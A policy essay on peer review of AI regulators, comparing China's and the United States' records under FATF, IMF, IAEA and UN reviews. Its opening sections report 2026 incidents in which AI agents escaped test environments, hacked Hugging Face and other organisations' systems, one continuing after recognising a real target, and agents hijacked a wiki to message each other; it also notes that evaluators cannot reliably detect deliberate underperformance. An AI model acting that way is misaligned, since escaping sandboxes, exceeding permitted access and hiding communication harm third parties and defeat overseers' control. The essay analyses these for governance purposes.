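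OpenAI had missed several warnings. A team at the company saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the technical document that the agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into some of OpenAI's systems.

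The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 24 July it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. OpenAI's models had exploited a software flaw to get out, but *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had internet access through a misunderstanding with a contractor, although Anthropic had told them they did not. One of the three models, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real, while an internal research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to models pursuing goals of their own, and said it was arranging an independent review. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

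No regulator discovered either company's incidents. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in and reported that an AI agent was responsible before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing until the company told them. A review team visiting any national regulator in June 2026 would almost certainly have heard nothing about these cases, because Anthropic didn't yet know about its own and OpenAI hadn't recognised how serious its problem was.

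### The European Commission's response

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, could interview company staff during investigations, and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. In late August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

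OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

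By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it could do so that month or in January, and could eventually fine the companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

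The research exemption is the main legal obstacle. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers escaped models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission, because in the Act that phrase means planned trials outside the laboratory, and both companies thought they were testing in isolation.

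A review would still be worth having because peer reviewers could ask to see correspondence that isn't public. For example, OpenAI separately sent the Commission an incident report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki to pass messages to each other. The Commission confirmed that it had the report but wouldn't say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" rule or whether the Commission enforced it.

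### What reviewers could still record

Reviewers could avoid the double omission by starting from a list of areas where frontier AI is used, including those outside the regulator's remit. For each area, they would ask whether any authority has the power to act, people who can do the work, and information that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A "no" would go into the report as a finding about the country, even if the regulator had done nothing wrong. The EU's entries in December 2026 might look like this.

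| Area | Power | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Yes, since August 2026 | AI Office | Reports from developers, formal requests and access to models |
| Internal use | Disputed | The same office | Mainly what developers disclose, plus incident reports and whistleblowers |
| Exclusively military or intelligence use | None for the AI Office | None in the AI Office | None by right |

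The staff column should give a number as well as a name. Before the AI Office's new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Even with the 38 extra people, that's a small group to examine replies from more than 30 companies. Reviewers could also ask how many of those staff can test a model themselves.

Reviewers would learn more about internal use from a few direct questions than from reading the statute. Can the regulator name the most capable model now in use inside each developer in its territory? How and when did it learn about the 2026 incidents? Has it ever asked a developer about an unannounced model? A regulator that couldn't answer any of these would have a poor record on internal use, whatever its law allowed. Reviewers could reach that conclusion without seeing company secrets.

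Military use would be harder to review, because almost every country would receive the same finding, and a government is unlikely to feel embarrassed by a criticism that also applies to its neighbours. Reviewers could ask about whoever oversees military AI instead of the regulator, such as a parliamentary committee, an inspector general or a testing office inside the ministry. They would ask whether that body employs people who understand the models, and whether it and the civil testers warn each other about weaknesses in a model that both sides use. A government could answer without describing its weapons. Some would still refuse, and the reviewers could note that in their report.

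Reports should also print the limits of a rating next to the rating. "Compliant, for released models only" is clumsy, but it would make it harder for a minister to quote only the word "compliant".

### What inspectors and instruments would add

An inspector could check the developer's answers, but a reviewer of the regulator cannot. The EU's rules give an idea of the access this requires. The draft that the Commission published in March 2026 would let its evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it, with the same access as the developer's employees. It would also let the Commission make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing, according to Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The final rules came into force on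 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but testers' experience supports the case for deep access. Outside evaluators usually see only what a customer would see. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. In October 2026, METR reported that its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had revealed gaps that could be found only with access inside the firm.

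Inspection would have blind spots too. Inspectors need to know that a model exists before they can ask for it, and a developer with dozens of internal versions could show them an older one. A visit covers only a few weeks, and the system changes all the time. Uuk complained that the draft set no minimum length for an evaluation, although testers broadly agree that longer access gives better results. An international inspectorate would almost certainly have to stay out of military sites, as the IAEA mostly does.

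Technical verification would depend less on anyone's permission. Satellites can spot a large data centre from its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and researchers have proposed chips that would record how much computing a customer has done. These methods are not limited by a regulator's remit, so a military data centre could be as visible from orbit as a commercial one. They could help a government judge whether a rival was hiding a very large training run, which neither peer reviewers nor invited inspectors could settle.

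A satellite image shows the size of a building, and a record of computing shows that somebody trained a large model. Neither would reveal much about what the model can do or how a company uses it. For example, neither would show that a company had removed a model's safeguards or improved an existing model with relatively little extra computing. Chip records would also work only if manufacturers built recording into their chips and rival governments trusted it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have looked like ordinary data-centre activity, even to a government watching closely.

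## How China and the United States have fared under review

Most frontier AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so a review scheme that covered neither country would leave out the regulators that matter most. Both governments have years of experience with review in other fields, and they behave more alike than their speeches about sovereignty suggest. Both let foreigners examine their banks and nuclear regulators, but have resisted review when the subject became politically painful.

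### China's money-laundering evaluations

China became a full FATF member in 2007, according to the People's Bank of China's *FATF Publishes Mutual Evaluation Report on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Measures* (2019). IMF staff led the team for China's last full evaluation, which was in the country from 9 to 27 July 2018 (FATF, 2019). The plenary adopted the report in February 2019, when an American official held FATF's presidency. A Chinese official took over that July. FDD (2019) objected that China's own financial controls were not in order.

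FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rates China's effectiveness as substantial on three of 11 outcomes, moderate on four and low on four. Under FATF's 2024 procedures, one more poor effectiveness rating would have led to a referral that could put China on the grey list. Criminals could easily hide who owned a company, which also hampered the fight against corruption. The central bank had "little to no understanding" of the risks outside the financial sector.

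FATF put China in enhanced follow-up, and China had reported back three times by 2022. A legal adviser from Portugal's central bank analysed the third report, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2022). By then China had one of the top two grades on 31 of the 40 Recommendations and had begun requiring commercial companies to report their real owners.

Progress was slower on freezing the assets of people on UN sanctions lists. In 2022 China still had no legal basis for freezing these assets without delay. In January 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies, including the ministries of public security and state security, issued rules requiring such freezes (Zhou and Ouyang, *Latest AML rules to lift security*, 2026). China's next evaluation had begun two months earlier and runs until February 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). The timing looks like the rush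 before assessors arrive that FATF found in other countries. The IMF will again lead the evaluation (People's Bank of China, *Chinese Delegation Attends the Second Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV*).

China also takes part in reviews by the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from large economies. In October 2026 the Board published a comparison of how 19 jurisdictions would handle a failing bank. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). Mainland China's rescue funds had not reached their target size.

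### Reactors and the exchange rate

China invited an IRRS team in July 2010, when it was building reactors faster than any other country. The team advised it to give the nuclear regulator more staff and to pass a nuclear safety law. A follow-up team in 2016 found that China had acted on most of the advice, and the legislature passed the law in 2017. The Fukushima accident, between the two visits, probably did more than the reviewers to persuade China to make these changes. But China, unlike Japan, invited the reviewers back.

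The IMF had a much harder time reviewing China. In June 2007, over China's objections, its Board told staff to look for "fundamental" misalignment of exchange rates. Many American politicians believed that China was keeping its currency cheap to help its exporters, and the new wording would have let the IMF come close to saying so. The Board completed China's Article IV consultation in 2006 but did not complete the next one until July 2009.

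The IMF gave way first, telling staff in June 2009 that they no longer had to use the label. The Board discussed China the following month, and China let the IMF publish a summary of that discussion but not the staff report. In 2010 China agreed to publish the full report, in which staff called the currency substantially undervalued and recorded the government's disagreement. So China accepted published criticism once the criticism no longer came close to a formal finding that China had broken its obligations.

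### Trade, human rights and disease

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews the trade policies of its largest members every three years. Its secretariat writes a report, the government under review writes its own, and other members ask questions, but nobody can use the review to enforce the rules. When China joined, it also accepted an additional yearly review for its first eight years, which no other large economy had faced. In 2024 the secretariat complained that China disclosed too little about its subsidies. China takes part in these reviews and answers questions, but it has not become much more open about subsidies, the subject its trading partners care about most.

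More than 160 countries signed up to speak at China's January 2024 review under the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights. That left each with 45 seconds, and friendly governments used their time to praise China. China accepted 290 of the 428 recommendations. The ones it rejected included calls to act on the UN human rights office's findings about Xinjiang. The office had concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity.

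The World Health Organization got less cooperation from China. China did not volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation before the COVID-19 pandemic, though the United States had one in 2016. When an international team went to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origins of the virus, some members said that Chinese officials had withheld raw data on the earliest cases. That July, China rejected a plan for a second phase that included audits of laboratories. The Wuhan study was an investigation of one event, not a peer review, but an AI review that examined a particular accident would run into the same problem.

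### Who owns American companies

FATF criticised the United States in 2006 for letting people set up companies without disclosing who really owned them. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) gave the country the lowest possible ratings on the subject, both for its laws and for their effectiveness. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021, and companies had to start reporting their owners in January 2024. Less than three months later, FATF raised the legal rating from non-compliant to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

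The change lasted about a year. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, exempted American companies from reporting, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has collected about Americans, citing privacy and data security. American companies had filed about 15 million reports.

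FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF again rated the country low for effectiveness on company ownership and lowered its legal rating to partially compliant. The assessors calculated that the narrowed ownership rule would cover about 11,667 foreign companies a year, whereas the original was meant to cover 32 million. FATF wants the exemption for American owners removed within three years.

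Other reviewers had reached similar conclusions. Congress's auditor, the GAO, warned in May that the exemption might prolong the risks from shell companies. In June the OECD found the United States only partially compliant with a separate standard on ownership information (Pinner 2026, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*).

The Treasury headlined its announcement with FATF's recognition that the American system is effective. That is fair, since FATF rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial, but China and the United States have very similar weak points.

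| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Latest full evaluation | 2019 | 2026 |
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Outcomes rated low | 4 | 2 |
| Recommendations in the top two grades | 31 of 40, after follow-up in 2022 | 30 of 40 |
| Company ownership: law | Partially compliant, after follow-up | Partially compliant |
| Company ownership: effectiveness | Low | Low |
| Follow-up | Enhanced | Enhanced |

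FATF probably helped pass the American law, because its supporters in Congress could point to two bad reports. It could not protect the law from the next administration. The 2024 upgrade also shows the danger of rewarding a government for a rule only three months old. FATF caught the reversal within two years mainly because a full evaluation of the United States happened to be due.

### Where else Washington has said yes and no

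The United States agreed to an IMF assessment of its financial sector only after G20 leaders promised in November 2008 that all their countries would undergo one. The IMF finished the first in 2010 and repeated it in 2015 and 2020. The American nuclear regulator hosted an IRRS team in 2010 and a follow-up team in 2014, but the reviews covered only operating reactors. The United States also consults with the IMF every year and lets it publish the reports, including recent harsh ones about American debt.

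The United States attended its UN human rights reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020, but in August 2025 it announced that it would skip the next one, arguing that taking part would imply support for the Human Rights Council. It did not attend on 7 November, and the Council postponed the review until 2026. Only Israel had missed its review before, in January 2013, and it attended its rescheduled review that October.

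China, by contrast, has attended every one of its reviews, at least up to 2024, and then rejected the parts it disliked. Outsiders learn more from a government that attends, because it has to give its refusals in writing. American participation also depends more on who is president. One administration might welcome a review and the next might not attend, and an AI review held every two years would happen at most twice in a presidential term.

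### Who oversees AI in China

China has no single AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China handles most regulation of chatbots and similar services, alongside the industry, science and public security ministries. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Chinese authorities can therefore stop a release, unlike the British institute.

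Chinese regulators use this power mainly to control content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that developers must test for, starting with material that undermines "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The list leaves out the risks of AI helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The standards committee that issued it discusses both in a broader safety framework, updated in 2025, but that framework is guidance. The 2023 rules also expressly exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal deployment.

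China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government-backed telecoms institute, and it represents them abroad. It has no power over developers. A foreign institute would need to talk to the Association about testing and to the Cyberspace Administration about everything else.

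Chinese researchers have also taken some steps towards assessing other countries. The World Internet Conference's readiness index had contributors from the British Standards Institution, the French safety group SaferAI and several European universities, although everyone in its writing group worked for a Chinese institution. The World Internet Conference also calls for coordinated verification, so that countries can check one another's safety commitments and track them over time. It adds that the text does not represent the position of any country, so the call should not be read as an offer from the Chinese government.

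### Two organisations

China is not in the Network. As the members prepared for their first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) warned that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. It suggested admitting Chinese individuals, university centres or research organisations as associates or observers, who could join working groups but not vote. This might suit joint testing, where results matter more than votes, but it would suit peer review badly because China would again face a standard that others had adopted without its agreement, as it did in 2007.

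Beijing has since founded an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and reports ten African members. Any sovereign state can join.

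WAICO's announced purposes are mostly about development. A month before the signing, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a platform for cooperating on innovation and closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. None of this requires members to examine one another's regulators. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes two diverging paths, WAICO and an American approach built on export controls. That contrast is slightly too simple, since the Network is mainly about measurement and Brazil has its own AI safety institute, but the two memberships do reflect the rivalry.

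### Two readings of China's record

Having helped to write a standard probably makes China more willing to accept technical review, but a reason to join seems to matter more. In the exchange-rate dispute, China stopped cooperating over a rule that it had voted against and resumed when the IMF softened it. China was also already a member when FATF revised its Recommendations in 2012. But it joined both FATF and the WTO on terms that others had written, and it accepted extra scrutiny to get into the WTO. Membership was worth a lot to a country with so much trade and so many banks abroad. No country yet needs a good AI review in order to sell anything.

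China's openness to review seems to depend less on which agency holds the facts than on how much they could embarrass the leadership. A pessimist could say that China will not open matters handled by its security agencies to review, and that these already include frontier AI. Xinjiang fits that view, but FATF fits it less well. The 2019 assessors rated China substantial on investigating terrorist financing, which they could hardly have done without evidence from the police. The Ministry of Public Security was also part of the Chinese delegation to the October 2025 plenary, according to the People's Bank of China's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Fourth Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV* (2025). In Wuhan, by contrast, the missing information was about patients and laboratories.

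If that is right, reviewers could probably learn which Chinese laws apply to frontier models, how many people test those models and whether an official can delay a release. They would probably learn very little about an escaped agent, a stolen model or work for the armed forces. The same may be largely true of the United States, as September's dispute over British testers suggests.

### What a review of Chinese AI oversight would need

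China's top leaders would have to invite the reviewers, because a minister could not order the Cyberspace Administration to answer a questionnaire. The agency is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Reviewers who looked only at state bodies would miss some of the people who make the decisions.

The standard would need to define independence carefully. No Chinese regulator is independent of the Party, so requiring that would prevent the review from starting. The IAEA has a narrower requirement that regulators be separate from bodies that promote the industry, and China's nuclear regulator belongs to the environment ministry rather than the energy administration. AI reviewers could ask whether the officials who approve a model also have targets for the growth of the AI industry. They would have to acknowledge in the report that this covers only part of what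 most democracies mean by an independent regulator.

The team would also need a leader acceptable to Beijing. The IMF leads FATF's review of China, so the report isn't drafted mainly by officials of rival governments. AI has no equivalent of the IMF, but a former regulator from Singapore or Brazil might be able to lead the team, with a UN or OECD secretariat handling the documents. Several reviewers would need to read Chinese, because a translated summary of a law may leave out an important exemption.

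Testing would be easier in China than in the United States in one respect, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Reviewers could download a model and test it for dangerous capabilities at home, and nobody could withdraw their access. They could then ask what the Chinese authorities had found before the model's release. If the authorities had checked only for political content, reviewers would see that when they compared the results.

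### Could rivals review each other?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best reason to think that peer review can work between China and the United States. China belongs to FATF and to the Eurasian Group, a regional body whose dominant founder is Russia. The United States belongs to FATF and the Asia/Pacific Group. All three bodies use the same FATF Recommendations, and American and Chinese delegates sit in the plenary that adopts the reports on both countries. When FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia stayed in the Eurasian Group and remained bound by the same standard.

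The Network and WAICO would first need such a common text, which they don't have. Otherwise, each group would write a standard that its own members passed, and their reviews of each other would amount to an exchange of accusations. Even with a common text, the two groups might trade leniency. An American official could, for example, offer a mild paragraph on the Cyberspace Administration in return for a mild one on internal deployment. Publishing both reports on the same day, with ratings checked by readers from countries in neither group, would make such a bargain harder to hide.

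It would be wiser to review other countries before the United States and China. A team drawn from both WAICO and the Network could review Brazil, which already belongs to WAICO and has an AI safety institute, and then a Network member such as Singapore. American and Chinese reviewers would learn whether they rate the same evidence the same way, and neither country would have to give up much. Reviews of the two leading powers could follow, limited at first to their laws, their staff and the models they have already released. The American government would still have to let a Chinese official ask questions at an institute whose stated aims include countering authoritarian influence, which is hard to imagine at the moment.
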